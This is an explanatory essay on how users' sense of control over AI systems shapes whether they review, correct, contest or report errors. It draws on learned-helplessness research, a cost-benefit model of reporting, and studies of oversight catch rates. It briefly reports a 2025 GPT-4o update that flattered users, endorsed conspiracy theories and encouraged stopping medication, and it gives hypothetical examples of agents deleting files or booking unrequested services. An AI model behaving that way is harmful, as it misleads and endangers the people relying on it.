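# How users' sense of control affects whether they review, contest and report problems with AI systems

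## What users can do about an AI system's mistakes, and what a sense of control is

AI systems make mistakes, and the companies and agencies that run them rely on ordinary users to find some of them. A doctor checks a machine-written note before signing it, a viewer tells YouTube to stop showing a certain kind of video, and a loan applicant appeals an automated refusal. These are all examples of *oversight engagement*, which means anything users do to check or change an AI system. Most of it is voluntary, or at least hard to enforce, so it matters whether users think it accomplishes anything.

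In *Learned Helplessness in AI-Assisted Work*, published in the design magazine UXmatters in April 2026, Victor Yocco, a user-experience researcher at the software company ServiceNow, describes three ways that workplace AI tools frustrate users who try to correct or adjust them. In the first, a user overrides a price that the AI suggested, but the AI suggests the old price again in the next similar case. After three or four rounds, the user stops overriding it. In the second, a user reports an error through a feedback button, a support ticket or a remark to a manager, and hears nothing back. In the third, a user wants the tool to weigh different criteria but finds no setting for it. Yocco writes that each frustration is small, but together they convince people that their input changes nothing, so they stop giving it. He calls the result learned helplessness, after experiments on dogs that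 had stopped trying to escape electric shocks.

If he is right, the harm goes beyond annoying some employees. Developers lose corrections they could use to improve the system. Experienced staff keep private spreadsheets and check the AI against their own notes, where management cannot see it. The person responsible for catching serious errors no longer checks the AI's output closely.

Yocco bases all this on his own interviews with enterprise users, people who work with tools that their employer provides. He gives no sample size or data, so his essay cannot show how common the pattern is, or even that the ignored corrections caused the silence. It does offer a clear hypothesis from someone who has talked to a lot of users. Testing it requires separating three things that the essay combines: what users do, whether it works, and whether they believe it works.

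### Reviewing, correcting, contesting and reporting

*Reviewing* an output means looking at it closely enough to notice an error. *Correcting* it means changing the output or instructing the system to behave differently. *Contesting* a decision means asking someone with authority over it to reverse it. *Reporting* a problem means telling whoever is responsible for the system, or an outside body, that something went wrong, whether or not the user wants anything for themselves. The table gives an example of each for four kinds of system. The last column covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as editing files or making bookings.

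| | Recommendation feed | Automated decision | Chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Noticing that one topic has taken over the homepage | Checking the income figure behind a loan refusal | Looking up a reference in an answer | Reading a command before approving it |
| Correct | Pressing "Not interested" | Supplying the right income figure | Pointing out a wrong date and asking for a new answer | Undoing an edit and restating the instruction |
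| Contest | Appealing against the removal of one's own post | Asking the bank to reconsider | Appealing against an automated account ban | Disputing a charge for a booking nobody asked for |
| Report | Flagging a video that breaks the site's rules | Complaining to a regulator about discrimination | Flagging a reply that encouraged someone to stop their medication | Sending the developer a log of the files it deleted |

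Reviewing comes first, since users cannot correct, appeal or report an error they have not noticed. These actions also benefit different people. A successful appeal helps the person who made it, for example by getting them a loan or restoring a post that was removed. A correction usually helps the person who makes it, and helps others only if the developer adds it to the system they all use. Reviewing protects the reviewer and anyone who would have relied on the bad output, such as a patient whose medical record contains it.

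Reports are different because the person who files one often gets little or nothing from it. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that reports become useful largely when somebody pools them. Many similar bad experiences might indicate a fault in the system that a single one would not establish. The proposal is modelled on the database to which people in the United States report suspected side effects of vaccines. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, clinicians noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and took it for a general problem. Only analysis of the accumulated reports suggested that the increased risk was limited to younger men. By then, the people who had reported were already ill, and the finding was mainly useful to people not yet vaccinated.

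Discrimination poses the same problem. A refused loan applicant cannot tell from her own case whether the bank refuses people like her more often than it should. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), Dai and co-workers propose a database that would pool individual complaints as evidence of such a pattern.

What a report achieves depends largely on what the recipient does with it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond, so the complainant at least gets a reply. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation based on those patterns.

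A person may correctly believe that reporting will change nothing for her and still have a good reason to report. *Feedback + Control*, a guide from Google's People + AI Research group, lists altruism and personal usefulness as separate motives for giving feedback, each with its own weaknesses. One weakness of altruism is that people contribute less when somebody else has already expressed their opinion. This is a problem for pooled reporting, where it takes many reports of the same fault to establish a pattern. People may also stay silent for reasons other than believing that reporting is futile. As Dai and colleagues point out, they may find it too much work or not know that they can do it.

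### Perceived and actual control

Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, analysed more than 100 terms that psychologists have used for control, and distinguished between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Two of these matter most for AI systems. *Perceived control* is how far a user believes that their actions change the behaviour of the system or the organisation behind it. *Actual control* is how far the user's actions do change that behaviour.

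A sense of control has two parts. *The relationship between perception of control and mood*, following Skinner, distinguishes people's belief that they are effective from their belief that their actions are effective. Someone who cannot find the appeal form, or cannot work out what to write in it, doubts their own competence. Another person may fill it in perfectly but assume that nobody will read it, and so doubt that their action will affect the outcome. Yocco's hypothesis is about this second kind of doubt, but users can also lack competence for reasons unrelated to past disappointments. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) deals with users who sense that something is off in their feed but cannot say what they would rather see. A page of topic sliders doesn't help them because they don't know which one to move.

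Actual control has a stricter definition. Laboratory studies of the kind summarised in *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* count four kinds of event: the person acts and the outcome follows (*a*), the person acts and it does not follow (*b*), the person does nothing and the outcome occurs anyway (*c*), or nothing is done and nothing happens (*d*). A standard measure of control is then the difference between two proportions:

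control = *a* / (*a* + *b*) − *c* / (*c* + *d*)

Suppose an unwanted topic disappears within a week from the feeds of 60 out of 100 people who press a button, and from the feeds of 50 out of 100 people who do not. The button raises the chance that the topic disappears by 10 percentage points (0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1), yet it appeared to work for all 60 people who pressed it and saw the topic disappear. Individual users never see the comparison group, and researchers seldom have one outside the laboratory.

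It is much easier to ask people how much control they feel they have than to measure how much they actually have. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), participants rated their control over existing recommenders at 2.77 on average, and their control over a prototype with visible settings at 4.51. These ratings measure perceived control, so a prototype with convincing settings might score the same even if the settings did very little. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human–computer interaction and found that only 33 dealt with both people's material ability to affect things and their experience of doing so, while 80 dealt only with the ability and 46 only with the experience.

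People may or may not have control, and in either case they may or may not feel that they do. An experiment unrelated to AI produced all four combinations. In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025) exposed 130 healthy young adults to bursts of noise and unpleasant electric shocks, and told them that pressing the correct key would stop both. This was true for 50 of them and false for the other 80. Participants rated their control five times, and a statistical model grouped them by whether their ratings were low, rising or medium.

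| | Rising or medium perceived control | Low perceived control |
|---|---|---|
| Control was real (50 people) | 42 | 8 |
| Control was not real (80 people) | 38 | 42 |

Nearly half of the people with no control still felt some, though the model identified no "high" group among them. The eight people who had control but hardly felt it are harder to interpret. They pressed the correct key about 26% of the time, compared with 54% and 63% in the other two groups with real control, so perhaps they felt powerless because they had never worked out which key did what. Users of AI systems can easily end up in the same position, with control available to them that they do not manage to use.

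YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button is a fair example of control that is both real and felt. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) ran simulated accounts in August 2022 that watched 40 videos on one topic and then repeatedly tried to get rid of it. Pressing the button cut the topic's share of homepage recommendations by 49% on average, and the channels it had been used against almost disappeared. In a survey of American adults, people who had used the button rated its effectiveness at 4.10 out of 5.

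Users may doubt a control even when it works. The "Not interested" button removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations, far more than the button in the same menu that removes a named channel, while accounts that did nothing saw no significant change. But 44% of respondents had not known that "Not interested" existed, and those who had used it rated it at 3.42, lower than the channel button. Perhaps this is because users can easily see that a channel has disappeared, but not that the mix of topics is gradually shifting. Telling people about the button would make them aware of it but would not remove this doubt. *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023) also reports that people value control over recommendations, but that offering it can make them wonder whether the control is an illusion.

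Users can feel in control of a system without having any real control over it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a 2018 study by Vaccaro and colleagues in which users reported higher satisfaction with a system whose controls had random effects. A *placebo control* like this has no real effect but may make users feel in charge. Satisfaction is only an indirect sign of that feeling, but the feeling is easy to produce, even in people who are not vain or foolish. In the experiments in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, participants often claimed to control events that they did not influence, and they tended to do so when the events happened to coincide with what they were doing. Feeds change constantly, so there are many opportunities for such coincidences. Other controls have some effect, but not the one users expect. Google PAIR warns that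 a "show more/less of this" button may only filter what is displayed and leave the model unchanged, while the user supposes that the model is learning.

**Neither real nor felt.** The employee in UXmatters whose price override never sticks has no control over the price and feels he has none. He says, "There is no point in trying to change it." This is a *futility belief*, the belief that correcting, appealing or reporting will make no difference, and for that tool it is accurate. "Learned helplessness" is therefore a slightly odd name for his state, since the term is most useful for people who stay passive when action *would* work. We would know whether he is helpless in that sense only if somebody fixed the tool and he still did not try. Raising his sense of control without fixing anything would replace a true belief with a false one.

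None of this evidence comes from chatbots or AI agents, and applying it to them takes some care because one action can have different effects at different levels. If a user tells a chatbot that a date is wrong, the next reply will probably change, but the underlying model will not. If a user refuses an agent permission to delete a folder, the effect is immediate and visible, but the agent may propose the same deletion again tomorrow. Even YouTube's buttons worked in only one place; Liu and colleagues found no significant effect on the recommendations shown beside a video as it plays.

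Users can also have control as a group while each has almost none individually. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained online that it had begun to flatter them, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking medication. About a week later the company withdrew the update. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and retweets helped by showing how many people had the same complaint. Together those users had a good deal of actual control, but OpenAI would very likely have withdrawn the update even if any one of them had stayed silent.

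### Influence over the system and control over one's own use

When people say they do not feel in control of an app, they often mean that they cannot stop using it. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) examines this other kind of control. Participants said that recommendations, advertisements and autoplay mostly made them feel less in control in the YouTube app, while playlists, search and statistics on their own viewing made them feel more in control. More choice did not help by itself. When asked to sketch designs that would undermine control, participants covered the home screen with endless video recommendations.

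Viewing statistics may help someone put the phone down at eleven, but they don't change how the recommender works. A viewer can also press "Not interested" all evening, change her homepage considerably, and still watch for two hours longer than she meant to. Some features affect both kinds of control. Switching off autoplay, for example, changes what the app does and probably how long the session lasts.

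Whether users engage in oversight depends on their influence over the system. A daily time limit on a chatbot may be good for the person who sets it, but if the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, setting a limit doesn't stop others from receiving that advice or alert anyone who could fix the problem.

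## Theories of why people give up or speak up

The explanation in UXmatters comes from experiments on dogs, and the psychologists who ran them have since changed their minds about what the dogs learned. A much simpler possible explanation is that a user who stops reporting errors has decided, perhaps correctly, that reporting isn't worth the time. The two explanations lead to different expectations about what would get that user to start reporting again.

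### Learned helplessness

Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, gave dogs electric shocks they could not escape, then later put them in a box where they could escape. The dogs did badly at escaping. Stronger shocks in the box did not help, so the dogs had probably not just got used to being shocked. Dogs paralysed by a drug during the first shocks also did badly, so they had not learned a movement that got in the way of escaping.

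In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) tested whether the lack of control was responsible. They strapped 16 dogs into harnesses and gave each one 64 shocks. Eight could end a shock by pressing a panel with their heads. For the other eight the panel did nothing, and their shocks lasted as long as the first group's had on average. Another eight dogs received no shocks at this stage. A day later all 24 went into a box with two compartments, where they could escape a shock by jumping over a shoulder-high barrier.

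| Experience in the harness | Average failures to escape in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Could end the shocks | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Could not end the shocks | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Both groups in the harness received the same amount of shock, so Seligman and Maier concluded that the difference came from control. The dogs with the useless panel had learned that a shock was just as likely to stop whether they acted or not, so the two proportions in the formula for actual control were equal. They expected the same in the box and had no reason to try. They also seemed slow to learn from success, since a dog that jumped the barrier often went back to sitting through the shocks.

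In a second experiment, some of the dogs learned to escape in the box before they received inescapable shocks in the harness. Back in the box, they did about as well as dogs with the same early training that had been strapped into the harness but not shocked. Their earlier experience of control had also made them more persistent in the harness, where they pressed the useless panels more than dogs without that experience.

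In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, Hiroto (1974) ran a similar test on 96 students, using a loud tone instead of shocks. He gave two of his three groups a button and told them they could do something to stop the tone, but the button worked for only one group. All three groups then used a sliding knob that did stop the tone. Students who had had the useless button failed to stop it in more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for those whose button had worked and 11% for those who had skipped the first stage. This comparison isolates the effect of control less well than the one with dogs, because students with the useless button heard more noise (about 5 seconds per trial, against 1.4 for those with the working button), although both groups rated the tone as about equally unpleasant.

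Hiroto also varied what people believed about the knob. He told half of them that stopping the tone depended on their skill, and the other half that it was a guessing game and that he controlled the answer. The knob worked the same way for everybody, but those who thought they were guessing acted before the tone started in only 3.2 trials on average, compared with 6.1 for the others. They were no more likely to leave the tone running to the end. So perceived control affected what people did even when actual control was identical.

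Students who generally believed that their own actions determined what happened to them pressed the useless button a median of 21 times, while those who put outcomes down to luck or other people pressed it 5.5 times. To explain this sort of persistence, Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm argued in 1975 that people who expect to have control react to losing it by trying harder, often angrily, and become helpless only after repeated failure. People who never expected any control give up much sooner. An employee whose price override disappears might therefore enter it again with a longer note, then write to the support desk, then complain to her manager, and only then give up. Anyone who measured her engagement before she gave up would think the tool had made her more active.

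### How far helplessness spreads

Helplessness can carry over from one kind of task to another. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that people who had faced unsolvable problems later did badly at escaping noise, and that people who had faced inescapable noise later did badly at anagrams. But helplessness doesn't always carry over, and the original theory gave no way to predict when it would.

Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, proposed that whether people give up depends on how they explain their failure. Someone who notices that nothing they do makes a difference looks for a cause, and the cause they settle on shapes what they expect next. It can be lasting or temporary, affect many situations or only one, and lie in the person or outside them. In the paper's example, a researcher's article gets a scathing review. If she decides that she is stupid,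 she will expect her next article to fail as well, whereas if she decides that the editor is stupid, she only has to avoid that editor.

Suppose a user flags a dangerous chatbot reply and hears nothing. If she thinks the company was overwhelmed after a new release, she may well try again next month. If she thinks the company never reads reports, she will stop reporting to it but might still flag a problem with another company's chatbot. If she thinks no technology company reads them, she will stop reporting altogether. If she thinks she is hopeless at describing technical problems, she will also stop altogether, and she will feel worse about herself.

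The remedy for giving up also depends on the cause. Abramson and colleagues quote the psychologist Albert Bandura, who thought that people who doubt their own competence need to build skills and confidence, whereas people who doubt that acting will have any effect need an environment that responds to the skills they already have. For example, a tutorial on writing bug reports won't help someone who already writes good reports but whose reports go unread.

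Researchers disagree about whether blaming the company is enough to make a user helpless. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, a 1976 experiment, depressed people who had failed at unsolvable problems did much better on later anagrams if they blamed the problems and not themselves. The paper concluded that failure makes people helpless only when it lowers their belief in their own competence. Abramson and colleagues argued that people also stop trying when they believe nobody could succeed, and that they lose self-esteem only if they blame themselves. Yocco's employees mostly seem to blame the tool, so if the 1976 conclusion is right, they are not helpless in the psychological sense and have just stopped using a feature that doesn't work.

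### The 2016 revision

Maier and Seligman (2016) wrote in *Learned helplessness at fifty* that their original theory, in which animals learn to be passive, "got it backward". Passivity is animals' default response to prolonged unpleasant events, and they overcome it by learning that they have control.

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe evidence from rats, much of it from Maier's own laboratory. The rats receive shocks to the tail, which some of them can end by turning a wheel. The shocks activate the dorsal raphe nucleus, a group of serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, and this makes the rats passive later. If a rat can end the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and suppresses the brainstem response. When researchers switched off the prefrontal cortex, rats still learned to turn the wheel and ended the shocks just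 as quickly, but afterwards they were as passive as rats that had never had control. When researchers stimulated the same area in rats with no control, those rats later escaped normally.

Real control protected the rats only if their brains registered it. Female rats turned the wheel as well as males did but got no protection, apparently because they learned the action as a habit, without tracking whether it stopped the shocks. Baratta and colleagues say no human parallel to this sex difference is known.

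The revision also helps explain why the dogs' helplessness usually wore off in two or three days. If they had learned that action was useless, they should have remembered it. The effect lasted longer in dogs that had also failed in the box. Of the six worst performers in Seligman and Maier's first experiment, five still failed every trial a week later. Protection from earlier control can last much longer. Rats that had controlled shocks in adolescence still benefited 56 days later, as adults.

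Applied to AI systems, the 1967 theory roughly implies that ignored corrections do the damage, so developers should avoid ignoring them. The 2016 theory implies that it matters more for users to notice that a correction has worked, preferably early on. But both theories are based on experiments with painful shocks, and an ignored bug report is a minor annoyance, so the brainstem mechanism probably has little to do with how users react to one. UXmatters lists the 2016 paper among its references but describes the 1967 theory, in which passivity is learned. This mismatch may not matter much in practice, because the idea most likely to apply to office software is simply that people who expect no result don't try.

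### Weighing the cost of one more report

That part can be stated without any reference to helplessness. A user reports a problem if

*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the chance, as the user sees it, that the report will make a difference, *B* is the benefit if it does, and *C* is the cost of reporting.

Suppose, for example, that a successful report saves the user 10 minutes of later trouble and that filing one takes 2 minutes. Reporting is then worthwhile as long as the user believes the chance of success is above 1/5. Suppose also that after *k* reports, all of them ignored, the user puts this chance at 1/(*k* + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the right estimate for someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely.

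| Reports ignored so far | Believed chance of success | Expected benefit (minutes) | Cost (minutes) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 5.0 | 2 | Report |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3.3 | 2 | Report |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 2 | Report |
| 3 | 1/5 | 2.0 | 2 | Indifferent |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1.7 | 2 | Stop |

After three ignored reports, the user is indifferent between reporting and not reporting, and after four she stops. Her choices are reasonable given what she has seen. If the company then hires someone to read the reports, she gets no evidence of the change because she no longer files any, and her estimate of a report's chance of success stays at one in six for as long as she uses the product. Her behavior looks the same as that of the dogs in learned helplessness experiments, which sat through shocks they could escape.

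A more far-sighted user would keep reporting a little longer, because each report also gives some evidence of whether reporting works. The fifth report takes about 0.3 minutes more than it is expected to save. But it has a one in six chance of succeeding, and if it does, the user's estimate of the chance that a report works rises to 2/7. Each later report is then expected to save about 0.9 minutes more than it takes. The fifth report is therefore worthwhile for anyone who expects at least three more problems afterwards. Even a far-sighted user will eventually stop if nobody ever answers.

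The model also reproduces the lasting effect of early control. If a user's first three reports succeed, she becomes indifferent only after 15 ignored ones. No special mechanism is needed to explain why people who started with a responsive system persist for longer, though one may still exist.

People don't do these sums before clicking a button, and the benefit is hard to define. It may include helping other people, which is one of the main reasons to report. People may also value having their say even when it changes nothing, which experiments on ignored voice have tested. If so, part of the benefit doesn't depend on *p*, and people will keep reporting for longer than the table suggests.

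### Leaving, complaining and keeping quiet

Besides reporting a problem or doing nothing, a user can stop using the system. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers of a failing business, or members of a failing organisation, can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of improving it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives them more reason to complain.

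The two responses can interfere with each other. Hirschman noticed that the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service would have complained the loudest, but they were also the first to switch to lorries. The state covered the railways' losses, so losing customers did little to force a change.

Dissatisfied chatbot users can switch to a competitor within a minute, and the company then learns at most that they have left, not which answers were wrong. Benefit claimants cannot switch, because there is no rival agency to apply to. Employees can exit only partly. They cannot drop a tool that their employer requires, but some of Yocco's interviewees keep a private spreadsheet and rely on that instead, so they still appear in the tool's usage statistics.

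People who can neither leave nor change anything may keep quiet, a response that management researchers have studied in workplaces. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that employees often share two beliefs, that speaking up about problems is not worth the effort and that it is dangerous. The first is a futility belief. The second might deter an employee from telling her manager that the AI tool he championed makes mistakes. Fixing the reporting channel will not get employees to speak up if they fear being punished for using it.

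Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos made a related distinction in 2001 between two kinds of silent employees. Some are unhappy about their silence, know what they would say, and would speak if conditions improved. Others have accepted the situation so thoroughly that they hardly think about alternatives any more, and Pinder and Harlos expected these employees to be much harder to get to speak up again. The cost-benefit model fits the first kind quite well but the second poorly, because someone who no longer considers reporting isn't weighing its costs.

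### Digital resignation

A similar argument appears in privacy research. Many people say they worry about what companies do with their data but hand it over anyway. *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) argues that people want control over their information but feel unable to get it, so they stop trying. Draper and Turow consider this a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine business practices encourage it. Advertisers and others with an interest in avoiding regulation have instead treated people's sharing of data as a sign that they make an informed trade, giving up some data in return for useful services.

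In an interview for Policy & Internet, *We aren't "rational actors" when it comes to privacy*, Draper said that privacy choices are so hard to navigate that people may come to accept practices they dislike as inevitable. Companies also provide settings that create an illusion of control. A user can decide which friends see a photo but has little say over what the company does with the data attached to it, or with the record of who liked it. When something goes wrong, she is likely to blame herself for choosing the wrong setting.

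Companies can encourage people to feel both powerless and in control because the two feelings concern different things, one the photo and the other the data. A user busy with the available settings may also not ask for others. Draper left open whether companies intend any of this, saying that the effect is the same either way. *Data disaffection* (Grover, Widera and Ananny, 2025) goes further and describes the acceptance of data collection as a shared feeling that shapes commercial practices as well as individual users.

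Giving up can be rational for an individual even when collective action might work. One person who spends an evening on privacy settings may achieve almost nothing, but a million people complaining together might achieve something. Draper worries that feelings of powerlessness discourage this sort of joint action. Pooled reports of AI errors can likewise reveal a fault that no single report could. If every user correctly judges that her own report will make no difference and stays silent, the group loses influence that it had.

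The theory also fits some AI systems better than others. Data collection happens out of sight, so people rarely find out whether their efforts worked. People who correct a chatbot's answer or refuse an agent permission can see the immediate result, so they have little reason to feel resigned about those actions. But they can't see what happens to their feedback after they press the thumbs-down button, just as they can't see what happens to their data.

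### What happens when control comes back

Repairing a broken reporting channel without telling users would do little to distinguish these theories, because they mostly predict that users won't return. The helpless user doesn't try, and the calculating user doesn't know that the channel now works. The predictions differ only when some information reaches users or the effort of reporting changes. The table applies the earlier example to someone who has stopped after four ignored reports.

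| What changes | Learned helplessness (1967 version) | Cost-benefit account |
|---|---|---|
| The channel works again, but the user doesn't know | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| The company announces the repair, and the user now thinks the chance is 1/2 | Slow to resume, because passivity can outlast the facts | Reports the next problem |
| A colleague persuades the user to file one more report, and it succeeds | May lapse into silence again | Continues, because the believed chance is now 2/7 |
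| Reporting takes 1 minute instead of 2 | Little change | Resumes, because 1.7 minutes is more than 1 |

The best-known evidence that helplessness outlasts its cause is an experiment on four dogs, described in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968). The dogs had failed to escape shock in two sessions a week apart. The researchers removed most of the barrier to the safe side and called to the dogs from there. One dog started to escape. The researchers put leashes on the other three and had to pull them across 20, 35 and 50 times before they went on their own. After that, all four escaped or avoided the shock on every trial, with the barrier back at full height.

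UXmatters describes this line of research as showing that people and animals begin to act again once their actions have results. That is true but incomplete, because three of the dogs did not escape even when they had an easy route and an invitation to use it, and the researchers had to pull them along it on leashes. If users were like these dogs, a better feedback form and a friendly email would bring back only a few, and the company would have to find some way to get the rest through the process repeatedly. However, the study had no comparison group, and the researchers chose dogs that had repeatedly failed to escape.

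People may recover more easily. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, participants became passive after repeated unpleasant events they could not control, but began to avoid such events again when a new situation gave them control. Hiroto's students also had real control in a new situation, but those who had earlier been given a useless button still failed in more than half of the trials. Perhaps control was easier to notice in one experiment than in the other. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* suggests that past failure may bias people against seeing that effort would now be worthwhile. If so, it would matter a great deal how obvious the control is.

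Neither human experiment quite matches the situation of a user who has given up on a particular button. Both experiments moved people to a new task, but she would have to return to the button that didn't work for her. Digital resignation adds a complication, because a resigned user has reason to distrust an announcement from the company that ignored her. She might respond only to something she can check herself or that an outsider guarantees.

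### Other reasons for low engagement

Users may also do little to check or correct an AI system without having given up. The simplest reason is that they are satisfied, as when a tool suggests sensible prices and needs few overrides. However, Abramson and colleagues cite experiments in which people also became more passive, though probably not sad, when good things happened regardless of what they did. The evidence was mixed, but it raises the possibility that users could be pleased with an AI tool and still lose the habit of intervening.

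A user who doesn't check a tool's outputs has justified trust if errors are too rare to make checking worthwhile. Suppose that checking an output takes 1 minute and always catches an error, and that a missed error wastes 30 minutes. If one output in 100 is wrong, checking prevents an average loss of 0.3 minutes, less than the minute it takes, so skipping it is sensible. If one in 10 is wrong, checking prevents an average loss of 3 minutes and is worth doing. A user who skips it then because she assumes the tool is more reliable than it is has become complacent. She behaves just like a user whose trust is justified, so telling them apart requires knowing the tool's real error rate. The calculation also changes if a mistake harms someone else. A doctor who signs a machine-written note without reading it saves herself a minute, but the patient bears most of the risk.

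Fatigue is another reason people give up. Someone who has approved 80 requests from an AI agent in one morning may stop reading them closely, even though she knows the agent would stop if she refused. Fewer requests or a break might reduce this approval fatigue, but proving to her that refusals work would not. Lack of time is a similar problem, though it can affect users who are fully alert. A clinician with a full waiting room might gladly correct an error if it took ten seconds but not if it took five minutes.

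Finally, people may not know that they can do anything. Many respondents to Liu and colleagues' survey, for example, had not heard of YouTube's "Not interested" button, so they cannot have been discouraged by using it. Telling them about the button may be enough to make them try it, whereas users who believe that pressing it is futile already know where it is.

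## Measuring disengagement and telling it apart from satisfaction

Suppose users of a company's pricing tool filed 24 error reports in January and 6 in June. The tool may have improved, or its users may have given up on it. As UXmatters points out, satisfied users and helpless ones both rarely override a system and file few support tickets, so a product team cannot use those figures to tell the two groups apart.

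People may also rarely override a system because their workplace discourages or prevents it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an algorithm used in Poland from 2014 to 2019 that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers at the job centres had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff sent out automated debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. In either case, a low override rate would have been very little evidence of the system's accuracy or of whether staff felt helpless.

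### Three steps to a caught error

A better measure than the number of reports is the *catch rate*, the share of a system's real errors that users correct or report. To catch an error, a user has to inspect the output, notice the error and then act on it, so

catch rate = P(inspects) × P(notices, having inspected) × P(acts, having noticed)

Suppose the pricing tool made 50 errors in January. Users inspected 80% of them, noticed 75% of those they inspected, and reported 80% of those they noticed, which gives 50 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 24 reports. The table shows three ways the number of reports could fall from 24 to 6.

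| | January | June, if users stop acting | June, if users stop looking | June, if the tool improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Inspected | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Noticed | 30 | 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Reported | 24 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Catch rate | 48% | 12% | 12% | 48% |

If users have stopped acting, they have noticed 24 errors without reporting them, and the company should find out what is wrong with its reporting channel. If they have stopped looking, nobody has seen 40 of the errors. An easier form would then achieve almost nothing, but giving people fewer outputs to check, or more time to check them, might help. If the tool has improved, the company doesn't need to change anything. Somebody has to count the errors independently to distinguish the cases in the last two columns, because those columns match in every row between the first and the last, and even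 a perfect count of the errors users noticed would be the same for both.

The three steps show where reports are lost, but not why. Users who think reporting is futile may look for errors less, as well as act on them less, because they see little point in finding errors that nobody will fix. If the rates of looking and acting both fell to 40%, the company would again receive 6 reports (50 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.4).

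*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, divides the process into finer steps. Signs of a problem have to be available, and the overseer has to detect them and interpret them correctly. Acting then requires authority, skill, willingness and a feasible intervention. Like Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, the framework treats monitoring as a signal detection task. False alarms therefore matter as well as hits, since a user who flags every output catches every error but does nothing to separate errors from correct outputs. False alarms also help show why a user is catching fewer errors. Someone who has become reluctant to flag anything will flag fewer correct outputs too, whereas someone who has become worse at recognising errors may flag as many correct outputs as before.

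### Losses at each step

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, traced what happened to errors when 36 people supervised a coding agent. Each participant used the agent to write six short Python functions, two of which contained a silent defect, a mistake the automatic checks missed. For example, one function was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

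| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Where participants failed most often depends on what counts as looking. If any extra check counts, they looked in 92% of the tasks and recognised fewer than half of the defects in those tasks. If only a relevant check counts, they looked in 56% and recognised three quarters. On either definition, they fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised. They fixed two more by other routes, bringing the catch rate to 39%.

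Participants in this experiment could edit the code directly, so they had little reason to think that correcting it was futile, yet they missed most of the defects. Skill probably explains part of this. Beginners caught 17% of the defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A low catch rate is therefore poor evidence that people have given up, unless the rate used to be higher.

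The difference between noticing an error and acting on it was clearer in a study of AI-assisted marking. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, had 12 experts rate teaching videos and then showed them an AI's scores, 26 of which the researchers had replaced with wrong ones. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones, but they revised their own ratings about equally often, after seeing 21% of the wrong scores and 17% of the correct ones. The paper concludes that experts often recognise bad output without changing their ratings. Revision is a slightly odd measure of acting, though, since an expert who has already rated the video and thinks the AI is wrong should keep her rating. Researchers need to decide what the right action would be before they measure whether users act.

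Users can also act where the system doesn't record it. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), eight participants each supervised an AI agent through five tasks, and they went back and corrected a step in 33 of the 40 trials. In two document-processing trials, participants preferred to download the file and fix the error themselves, so the agent's logs alone would not have shown those corrections.

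### What each measure can separate

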